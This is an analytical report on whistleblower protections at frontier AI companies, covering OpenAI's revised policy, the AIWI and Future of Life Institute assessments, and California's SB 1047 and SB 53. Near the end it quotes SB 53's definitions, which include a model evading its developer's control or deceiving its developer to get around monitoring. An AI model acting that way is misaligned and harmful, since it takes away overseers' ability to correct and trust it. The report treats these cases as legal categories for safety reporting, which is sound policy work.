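In its 2024 policy, OpenAI stated only that it did not prohibit reports to government agencies. It now states more clearly that staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and do not have to notify the company first, and it promises to protect them if they act in good faith. At least for anyone who reads the current policy, this answers the most damaging allegation in the SEC complaint, that staff needed OpenAI's consent to report, but it does not show what the older contracts required.

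OpenAI's list of recipients now also includes Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline, which staff can use to report breaches of SB 53 or "potentially catastrophic safety issues". But an outside authority must be a body that makes or enforces laws, or one legally authorised to receive reports. A government institute that tests models but doesn't regulate anyone might not qualify. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI no points for protecting reports to specialist AI safety bodies, even though the company lets such bodies test its models before release.

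The ban on retaliation is more detailed too. OpenAI now defines retaliation as any adverse action taken because someone exercised their rights under the policy, or taken to discourage people from raising concerns. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and a pattern of isolating someone. Including the less obvious forms was sensible. One AI company employee told AIWI in an anonymous survey that using official channels would probably lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

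OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Without some such exception, nobody could criticise the work of a person who had once complained. But a manager who wants to get rid of a critic will usually say her performance was poor, and the policy provides no independent person to decide whether he is telling the truth. Sayidali and colleagues similarly say that almost no one could prove that a dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 was retaliation.

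### The policy against the letter's four principles

OpenAI comes closest to meeting the letter's first principle, that a company should not make or enforce agreements forbidding criticism over risks. It told the Future of Life Institute that its agreements contain no nondisparagement clauses except mutual ones. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* makes no exception for mutual agreements, so on a strict reading OpenAI still falls short.

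The first principle also forbids a company to punish criticism by interfering with vested equity. For this protection, staff have to rely mainly on the promises OpenAI made in May and June 2024, because its reporting policy protects only people who raise concerns inside the company or with an authority. The policy does not cover an employee who criticises a launch on social media using only public facts.

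OpenAI partly meets the letter's second principle, which calls for a "verifiably anonymous" process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. It has an anonymous process, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with using an outside provider to run a reporting channel. But staff have to trust the company's statement that it cannot identify them. Regular certification by an outside auditor would be one way to make anonymity verifiable, and the institute found no company whose system had it.

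Reports also go to Compliance first, and Compliance decides whether to tell the board's committee about them. Regulators receive a report only if the employee contacts them herself. No independent expert organisation receives reports under the policy, although OpenAI told the institute that whistleblowers could use an "external/independent third party". OpenAI may have meant the company that runs the hotline, which would not have the expertise the signers had in mind.

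On the letter's third principle, OpenAI lets staff give the authorities, but not the public, confidential information about risks. OpenAI defends its confidentiality agreements by distinguishing between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, a distinction it says matters for national security. The signers had already accepted that distinction in their third principle. The two sides differ over the large amount of confidential information that would be of no use to a competitor.

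Saunders gave the example of colleagues who don't care whether their systems make fair decisions. An employee could report this to the California Attorney General or to Congress without asking permission. If she took it to a newspaper, OpenAI could call that misconduct and expect her colleagues to report her. The kinds of misconduct it expects staff to report include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks."

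OpenAI rejects the letter's fourth principle, which would protect employees who make confidential information public after other processes have failed. Its confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from doing so, except where the law protects the disclosure. A researcher in San Francisco could report a serious danger through the Integrity Line, hear nothing for six months, and still violate her agreement by giving confidential test results to a journalist.

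An employee in Europe might be better protected. In the EU appendix, OpenAI acknowledges that the law may protect her public disclosure if she has already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action within the legal deadline, if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if she has good reason to fear that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The first condition is very close to the letter's fourth principle.

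European law does not give her complete freedom either. The appendix applies only in member states where OpenAI has at least 50 employees, and it covers possible breaches of EU law, though she does not have to be certain that the law applies. Still, OpenAI already has to accept a narrower version of the fourth principle in those countries, which weakens the argument that no responsible AI company could operate under such a rule.

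OpenAI described its position more favourably to the Future of Life Institute. The institute asked whether the company protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels failed, and OpenAI chose the strongest answer available, "full" protection. It added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, which is a better guide for employees in the United States than the answer itself.

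### AIWI's assessment

AIWI is the only outside group known to have discussed the policy in detail with OpenAI's leadership. It first assessed the 2024 version against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It also compared OpenAI's written promises with the practices the company had reported to the Future of Life Institute.

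Six specialists contributed to or reviewed the analysis, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who led the group behind the international standard on whistleblowing systems, and Sonya Smallets, a San Francisco employment lawyer. Two others came from Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the German organisation that hosts AIWI, so not all six were independent of AIWI.

AIWI identified seven main problems in the 2024 policy that could deter well-informed employees from using the system to raise safety concerns. One was the Legal department's central role. Staff could take concerns to Legal, which also answered questions about the policy, but a company's lawyers work for the company. The National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit led by Stephen Kohn, who filed the SEC complaint, advises employees to be especially careful about internal channels that lawyers run.

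AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI before the new policy came out. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment published 15 days after the revision, concluded that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI had given Compliance the central role, made AI safety a separate category and introduced deadlines. AIWI called the result the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company.

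The count is encouraging, but it includes partial improvements as well as significant ones, and AIWI described two of the three critical improvements as partial. AIWI also did not mention that the deadlines appear only in the part of the policy about misconduct, which makes the third improvement less useful to someone with a safety concern.

OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when it received the findings. If so, AIWI may have influenced some of the eight changes, but it was not responsible for all of them. OpenAI had another reason to revise the policy that month, because SB 53 had come into force eleven days earlier.

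Several gaps remain:

- **Independence:** The policy does not explain how independent Compliance is from Legal, human resources and the executives.
- **Appeals:** An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee.
- **Legal privilege:** OpenAI does not promise to refrain from using attorney-client privilege to keep discussions of a report secret. If it dismissed the employee and she sued, she might not be able to see what managers and lawyers had said about her.
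- **Monitoring:** OpenAI does not commit to measuring how well the system works or to publishing the number of reports and their outcomes.
- **SB 53:** The policy lacks commitments to some of the law's requirements for internal channels, such as monthly updates to the person who reported.

AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might do some of these things without writing them down, but an unwritten practice offers little reassurance to an employee deciding whether to risk her job.

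Without published figures, it is hard to tell whether the Integrity Line works. A small number of reports could mean that few things go wrong, or that few people trust the line. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American listed companies. Companies with more reports tended to pay fewer and smaller government fines and to face fewer serious lawsuits. This suggests that a company has little reason to be embarrassed by a high number, though the study does not prove that the reports caused the better outcomes.

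AIWI's praise applies only to the document, not to OpenAI's conduct since. Koch, who leads AIWI with Maximilian Nebl, was much more critical of the company in October 2026, after further dismissals there.

### When a policy binds the employer

An American employee usually cannot sue her employer just because it broke its own policy. Courts in many states, including California, sometimes treat a definite promise in a handbook as part of the employment contract, which can limit an at-will employer's freedom to dismiss people. But employers commonly have new staff sign a statement that their employment is at will and that no policy changes this, and courts generally take such statements seriously. AIWI describes these statements as standard at American technology companies, and found nothing in OpenAI's policy that would clearly make its promises enforceable beyond what statutes already require.

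Suppose an OpenAI engineer works in a state with no law like SB 53. She tells Compliance that a new model's safeguards are weak, although nobody has broken a law, and her manager dismisses her for it. He has plainly violated the policy, and OpenAI could discipline him. But no whistleblower statute would cover her report, and if she signed a statement that her employment was at will, she would probably lose a claim based on the policy alone.

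Where a statute does cover a report, the employee can sue under it, and the policy may help her in court. If OpenAI skipped its own procedures, her lawyer could use this as evidence that its stated reason for dismissing her was false.

OpenAI could remove most of the uncertainty by adding a sentence that gives staff a right to enforce the policy. AIWI asks every company in its publication campaign to do this. A company that intends to keep its promise not to retaliate would give up little by making it binding, although it might have to defend against some weak claims from people it dismissed for other reasons.

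AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious inside a company. It cites research by Kohn and others which found that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure probably makes internal reporting look more dangerous than it is, because most whistleblowers report internally first and employers cannot punish anonymous SEC informants they do not know about. According to the SEC's 2021 report, about three-quarters of its award recipients had first tried to raise the matter at work. Even so, the retaliation figure supports the advice to find out which laws apply before contacting Compliance.

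### What other AI companies have published

In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 other signatories called on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. They argued that the policies contain no trade secrets and that outsiders cannot judge them without reading them. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI had already published its policy. In December 2025 Anthropic became the second major AI company to do so.

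AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the published policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. Reports go to the executive in charge of those rules, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic expanded the reporting channels in February 2026 but kept its general whistleblowing policy private.

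Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full policies by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence. The institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using public documents and the companies' own survey answers:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
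| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The small differences among the top three mean little. The institute gave OpenAI no points for anonymous two-way communication, although the 2026 policy describes it. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6.

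Google's score depends heavily on its own description of policies that outsiders cannot read. Its public code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of late 2025, Google also claimed the strictest deadlines of any company that answered. It said that reports receive a final outcome within 90 days, and that there is a right to go to regulators if it misses a deadline. Google acknowledged that it has clauses limiting public disclosure, and a year later DeepMind staff petitioned to be released from one.

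Meta has a private whistleblower policy and told the institute in 2026 that it was developing a separate process for catastrophic risks. Its Chief AI Officer would be among those who receive the reports, which may discourage people from raising concerns about his decisions. Meta has also enforced a nondisparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir and faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

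xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. In late 2025 it reported that its policy covered violations of law but none of the other listed safety concerns, set no deadlines, and did not explicitly prohibit any of the listed forms of retaliation.

### Anthropic's nondisparagement terms

Anthropic also used nondisparagement clauses, though it did not threaten anyone's vested equity. McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in 2024 that the company had routinely put the clauses in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, three days before the Right to Warn letter appeared. He also wrote that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, even if they had agreed to keep it secret. But Anthropic would still honour its existing obligations, such as mutual agreements.

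In 2026 Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its agreements contained no terms that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. If some of the older mutual agreements are still in force, that answer is accurate only for its current contracts.

Neel Nanda, who signed the Right to Warn letter, had agreed to a concealed nondisparagement clause when he left Anthropic. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, he recalled that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing to sign. After an online discussion of such clauses began, he asked to be released, and Anthropic agreed. He then wrote that he had nothing very disparaging to say about the company, apart from his dislike of secret nondisparagement agreements.

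When Nanda wrote in June 2024 that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at Anthropic, readers could not have known that he had promised not to criticise the company. He seems to have meant what he wrote, since he said much the same after Anthropic released him from the promise, but until then nobody else had a good way to tell.

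## From the letter to legislation

California legislators passed two bills protecting AI whistleblowers in the sixteen months after the Right to Warn letter. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. SB 1047 already had a whistleblower section when the letter appeared, so the order of events does not show that the letter led to the laws.

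### SB 1047 before the letter

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

The 20 March version of SB 1047 already protected whistleblowers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a 2 April hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). An employee could give the state Attorney General information if she had reasonable cause to believe it showed that the developer was not complying with the bill. The developer could not stop her or retaliate against her, and had to tell everyone working on the models about these rights. The Attorney General could publish a complaint, or a summary of it, if that served the public interest.

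Wiener wrote a whistleblower section eight weeks before Vox's first article about OpenAI's exit agreements and eleven weeks before the letter, so neither was the reason he included it.

The bill protected only reports that a developer was breaking the bill's own rules, so its form was similar to that of section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute. In practice it would have covered more, because it forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a safety tester who expected such a release could have reported it as a violation.

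### What changed in the summer of 2024

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard SB 1047 on 18 June, two weeks after the letter. Its staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with the letter's first three paragraphs, though the staff misdated the letter by two days and attributed it to OpenAI employees alone. In making the case for the bill, they cited the signers' complaint that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks, and wrote that SB 1047 "seeks to strengthen those obligations".

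The whistleblower section before the committee that day had not changed since March, and the staff summarised it in the same words Senate staff had used in April. But Wiener now agreed to expand the protections, working with the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

By August he had done so. The bill now allowed employees to report a model capable of causing critical harm to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The National Law Review adds that the protections also covered contractors and subcontractors, and that the bill required developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns.

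Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, told The Markup that she had helped add these protections because people in the industry had reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. She also said the protections "should not be limited to the known risks of advanced AI", since these systems might cause harms nobody could yet predict. Her Assembly website reposted *California lawmakers are trying to regulate AI before it's too late* (Lee and Hussain, 2024), a Los Angeles Times article that began with Jacob Hilton, one of the letter's signers.

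Bauer-Kahan gave her reasons while the bill was still before the legislature, so she was not revising them in hindsight. But she described contracts that silence people, which Vox had reported on in May. Her explanation fits Vox's articles at least as well as it fits the letter.

### The signers, OpenAI and the veto

Two of the signers, Saunders and Kokotajlo, campaigned for the bill. On 22 August, they wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) names the Right to Warn letter and lists OpenAI's exit agreements first among its reasons not to trust the company.

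In August, two people who had helped write the Right to Warn letter backed SB 1047, settling for much less than the letter had asked for. The bill protected disclosures to government officials but not to the public, and they praised this as part of "a careful balance" that respected companies' intellectual property. It left out the letter's fourth principle, which would have protected people who published confidential information as a last resort. Joshua Achiam and other critics had attacked that principle in June.

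Kokotajlo told The Markup he believed that SB 1047, had it been in force, would have prevented Microsoft's unapproved 2022 test of GPT-4 in India or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful, because the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In June 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's public release, one of the bill's sponsors, the advocacy group Encode Justice, told the privacy committee that such models "do not yet publicly exist".

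On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). That was about nine times the number who had signed the letter.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047. According to Saunders and Kokotajlo, it mainly argued that regulation should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive AI developers out of California. The two replied that Congress had shown no intention of acting. They also pointed out that the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, so a company could not escape it by moving. They called OpenAI's objections bad faith, a harsh reading of arguments that many other companies also made. They argued more convincingly that OpenAI had already voluntarily promised to do most of what the bill required.

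Opponents of the bill concentrated on its testing requirements, the cost of compliance and the effect on models that developers release for anyone to download. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent legislators long letters against the bill but said little about its whistleblower section. When The Markup asked OpenAI about that section, the company pointed to its own whistleblower policy.

In his veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security", and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. The whistleblower section failed because he vetoed the whole bill for other reasons, which may be why Wiener made whistleblowers the focus of his next one.

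### The expert report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to advise on regulating the most advanced models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047, led it with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They published the final version of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025.

The experts found that many existing whistleblower laws focus on violations of the law. They noted that "actions that may clearly pose a risk and violate company policies" might still be legal, and gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol. They wrote that legislators "may consider" covering a broader range of activities, perhaps by borrowing the idea of good-faith reporting from cybersecurity. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly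 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the passage at length.

The experts also recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, for "stronger accountability benefits", according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

The signers of the Right to Warn letter had identified the same gap a year earlier. But in the passage the committee quoted, the experts based their finding on a survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions, including the United States and the European Union. Anyone who compared those laws with how AI companies work could have reached the same conclusion without reading the letter.

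### SB 53 from March to September 2025

SB 53 had a whistleblower chapter before the experts finished their work. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) preserves an early text, in which Wiener proposed adding a chapter on "Critical Risks in AI Foundation Models" to the Labor Code. At that stage the bill would only have protected whistleblowers and begun planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

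Wiener and his supporters later presented SB 53 as carrying out the experts' recommendations. That is fair for most of the finished law, but the whistleblower chapter came before the experts' report. A draft of the report was circulating that spring and may have helped shape the chapter, but Wiener's earlier bill already included protections for reports of danger in August 2024, before the expert group existed.

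The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 8 April, lists no timely opposition to the bill. Under this early version, an employee who sued only had to show that her report had contributed to the retaliation. The developer then had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to none on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

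In July Wiener added the duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and trade associations began to object. He also widened the whistleblower terms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, shows that the ban on blocking reports now covered contracts as well as company rules and policies. The ban also extended to outside firms that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk, and to those firms' employees.

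The table shows how the protection for reports of danger changed across both bills. Most of the narrowing happened in the first days of September.

| Version | Who could report a danger | How serious it had to be |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Nobody, unless the developer was also breaking the bill's rules | Not applicable |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Employees, contractors and subcontractors | An unreasonable risk of critical harm |
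| SB 53, March 2025 | Employees and contractors | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Employees, contractors and outside firms assessing risk | The same |
| SB 53, 2 September 2025 | Employees and contractors | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A "specific and substantial danger" from a risk of that size |

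By 2 September, however, the threshold had fallen from 100 people to 50, which makes it easier for a report to qualify. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of that day's version, still describes protections for employees and contractors.

Three days later, legislators removed protection for contractors and, at least for reports of danger, for most employees. To qualify, an employee now had to be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The July version had used very similar words to describe the outside firms it protected, which legislators removed in September.

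Under the July version of SB 53, a developer could not have used a contract to stop a specialist at an outside testing company from telling the Attorney General that a new model could plan an attack on a water system. After the September amendments, the privacy committee's staff wrote that third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors" no longer had protection. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* suggests that a good lawyer could still argue that some contractors are protected, but few people would want to rely on that before making a report.

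Employees outside the safety teams can still report violations of SB 53 itself, so they kept more protection than contractors did. A covered employee may report a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet if she reasonably believes it meets the threshold. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates the narrowing when it describes the law as protecting people only after harm has occurred.

### Who asked for the narrower terms

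The committee's staff wrote that the September changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Their list of changes included removing contractors, dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The staff did not say which opponents had asked for the removal of contractors.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the damage insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. If too many people had protection, he said, more of them might use it unfairly. He presented the final text as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets. Gandhi was defending a compromise he had accepted, but he had little reason to invent pressure from the companies.

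Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments. When the reporters asked his office for the names of those involved, a spokesperson answered, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but none of Wiener's direct correspondence. His staff confirmed that he had talked to TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, before the vote, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

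TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that SB 53 "rewrites California's already robust whistleblower protections for just one industry". They wanted the law to protect only reports of illegal conduct, because researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. Their point about clear lines deserves some weight, because a company needs to know in advance which complaints it may not punish.

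The groups' account of existing law was much weaker. They wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but that wording comes from the law for federal civil servants. They also cited a California statute on unsafe working conditions, which covers only danger to workers.

They still raised these objections after the bill no longer covered contractors, and they would remain opposed unless Wiener amended it further. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. Anthropic supported it and called its whistleblower protections clear. OpenAI was not on the committee's list of supporters or its list of opponents.

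Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and many labour, civil society and AI safety groups supported it. Some of the bill's supporters came to regret its final terms. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had backed an early draft partly for its broad whistleblower section, told the San Francisco Public Press that the section had been "winnowed down". The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, was also concerned.

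The amendments appeared in print at the end of one week, and the committee held its hearing on the following Thursday, 11 September. Its staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. A year earlier, David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, had testified at a US Senate hearing on the same panel as William Saunders. He said that lobbyists in California could take well-meant language and "at the 11th hour, turn it into something that is meaningless". The amendments to SB 53's whistleblower chapter did come late, but they did not make it meaningless.

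### How much the letter influenced the bills

The best evidence of the letter's influence concerns SB 1047. Committee staff quoted the letter on the first page of their analysis, and in the same document Wiener committed to expanding the whistleblower section. Bauer-Kahan then cited the silencing of insiders as her reason for the expansion. The change also addressed the signers' complaint that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", because it extended the section from broken rules to danger as well. The Markup made the same connection at the time. The people who drafted the change had certainly read the letter and thought it useful, though they might have made the change after Vox's reporting alone.

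The papers on SB 53 contain less evidence of the letter's influence. In April 2025 the sponsors argued that AI researchers would probably be the first to know about a danger, but that "company contracts may prevent them from reporting concerns". They described broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements as an industry practice. Their reasoning was very close to the letter's, but they cited neither the letter nor OpenAI's exit papers. By September the staff of the privacy committee, who had quoted the letter prominently the year before, were citing the expert report instead.

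The letter probably influenced SB 53 mainly through SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills, and the protection for reporting danger that he added to SB 1047 in the summer of 2024 was in SB 53 from March 2025.

The letter may have had a second indirect effect on the legislation by encouraging companies to build or improve internal reporting processes, which would have made a legal requirement easier to pass. The sponsors told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had such processes, so requiring one "would codify what is an emerging industry norm". OpenAI's Integrity Line was older than the letter, so it is a poor example of this effect.

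The signers were heard in California, but their own lobbying had no visible effect on the outcome. Saunders and Kokotajlo asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, as did about 120 other people from the industry, and he vetoed it.

The provisions SB 53 shares with the letter are weaker evidence of the letter's influence than they appear, because older laws could have supplied them. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal process, restricts contracts that prevent reports and covers some lawful dangers, all of which the signers had wanted in some form. But its ban on any "rule, regulation, or policy" that blocks reports repeats section 1102.5, and its phrase "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" comes from the civil servants' law, with the two adjectives in reverse order. California had also already limited NDAs through its Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, which lets workers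 speak about harassment and discrimination even if they signed an agreement not to. Ifeoma Ozoma, one of that act's sponsors, had written a handbook for technology whistleblowers.

New York's legislators also passed an AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The version they sent to the governor included whistleblower protections, but the state decided to rely on its existing whistleblower statute instead. That statute already covers more than violations of law, so New York did not need a separate one for AI.

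Organised advocacy is the main rival explanation for why SB 53 has a whistleblower section. Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were already sponsoring SB 1047 in April 2024, and the first two also sponsored SB 53. These groups had the time and staff to follow a bill through a dozen hearings and rounds of amendment, unlike the thirteen engineers and researchers who signed the letter.

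Advocates sometimes used the letter. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative asked legislators to protect people who go public when a company handles a report badly or the danger is urgent, citing the right to warn and the EU's whistleblowing directive as precedents. Legislators did not take up this proposal. They did lower the threshold for catastrophic risk, as the group had also asked, but nobody has published a reason for that change.

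On this evidence, California would probably have protected some AI whistleblowers even if the letter's thirteen signatories had stayed silent. The letter and the revelations about OpenAI's contracts more plausibly led to one particular change, the extension of protection to reports of dangers that break no law. Dividing the credit between the two is hard because they reached Sacramento within three weeks of each other and several of the same people were behind both.

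### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has a parallel bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is more closely tied to the SEC complaint than to the Right to Warn letter. Senator Grassley, by then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025. His office had received the whistleblowers' leaked letter to the SEC, and he had questioned Altman about OpenAI's contracts in August 2024.

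Two of his co-sponsors had also been directly involved in the OpenAI affair. Brian Schatz had led the five senators who wrote to Altman in July 2024, and Josh Hawley had co-led the hearing that September at which Saunders testified about OpenAI's exit agreements. California representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a matching bill in the House. Grassley had championed whistleblowers for decades, so these connections do not prove that the complaint caused the bill. But his involvement with AI companies' contracts is well documented and began with OpenAI's.

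The bill would protect employees and independent contractors, so it would help the outside tester whom California left out. It covers three kinds of report:

- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

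The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report violations of federal law, failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers, or security lapses that could let foreign entities steal AI technology. The last category would have suited Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned OpenAI's board about theft by foreign actors. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. Reports to journalists would remain unprotected.

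Under Grassley's bill, an employer could not make anyone waive these rights by contract, or force a dispute over them into private arbitration. OpenAI's 2024 exit release did both wherever the law allowed. The bill would not affect a nondisparagement clause that stopped someone from talking to a newspaper.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not ruled within 180 days, she could sue in federal court. She could win reinstatement, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs. At a company where equity makes up most of employees' pay, the size of the award would depend heavily on whether a court counted lost equity among her losses.

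In August 2026 Sayidali, Ganz and Koch urged Congress to get AI whistleblower protection right on its first try. They worried, among other things, that retaliation is hard to prove. Grassley's bill would give a dismissed employee a claim, but not the internal messages she would need to win it. The bill also leaves unclear what counts as an appropriate response to a danger, so a company that discussed a tester's warning and decided to release the model anyway would say it had responded.

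Congress had not passed the bill when they wrote. It probably still had not by October, because House Democrats asked Altman that month to promise not to fire whistleblowers, a request they would hardly have needed to make if the bill had passed. If the bill is still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

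## What SB 53 protects and what it leaves out

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. They allow some employees of the largest AI developers to report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. The rest of SB 53 gives the developers new legal duties, and section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, protects any employee who reports a breach of those duties.

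### The three definitions

The text of the Act, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by its size and its cause. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's work with a foundation model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

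- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm the model did not materially contribute to.

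A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and somebody is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

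SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The list of incidents therefore determines which jobs qualify, but a covered employee can report a danger before an incident occurs. Luskin (2025) seems to miss this when she objects, in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, that concerns should not have to end in such dramatic events before anyone can report them.

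The Labor Code definitions are also slightly wider than those in the rest of the Act. They refer to foundation models of any size, while the developers' duties apply to frontier models, which take more than 10^26 operations to train. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of its smaller models, even if the company has no duty to tell the state about it.

### Which companies the law covers

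The whistleblower sections apply to every frontier developer, and the Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

The Act does not create a public register of these companies. On 26 January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and put only OpenAI in the large class. That count is almost certainly too low now, because Anthropic and Google have since released much more capable models and both easily exceed the revenue threshold. xAI may also belong in the large class, because the Act includes affiliates' revenue and xAI merged with the social network X in 2025.

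The range of companies SB 53 covers may change again. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the choice of companies as one of the decisions California faces in putting the law into practice. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027.

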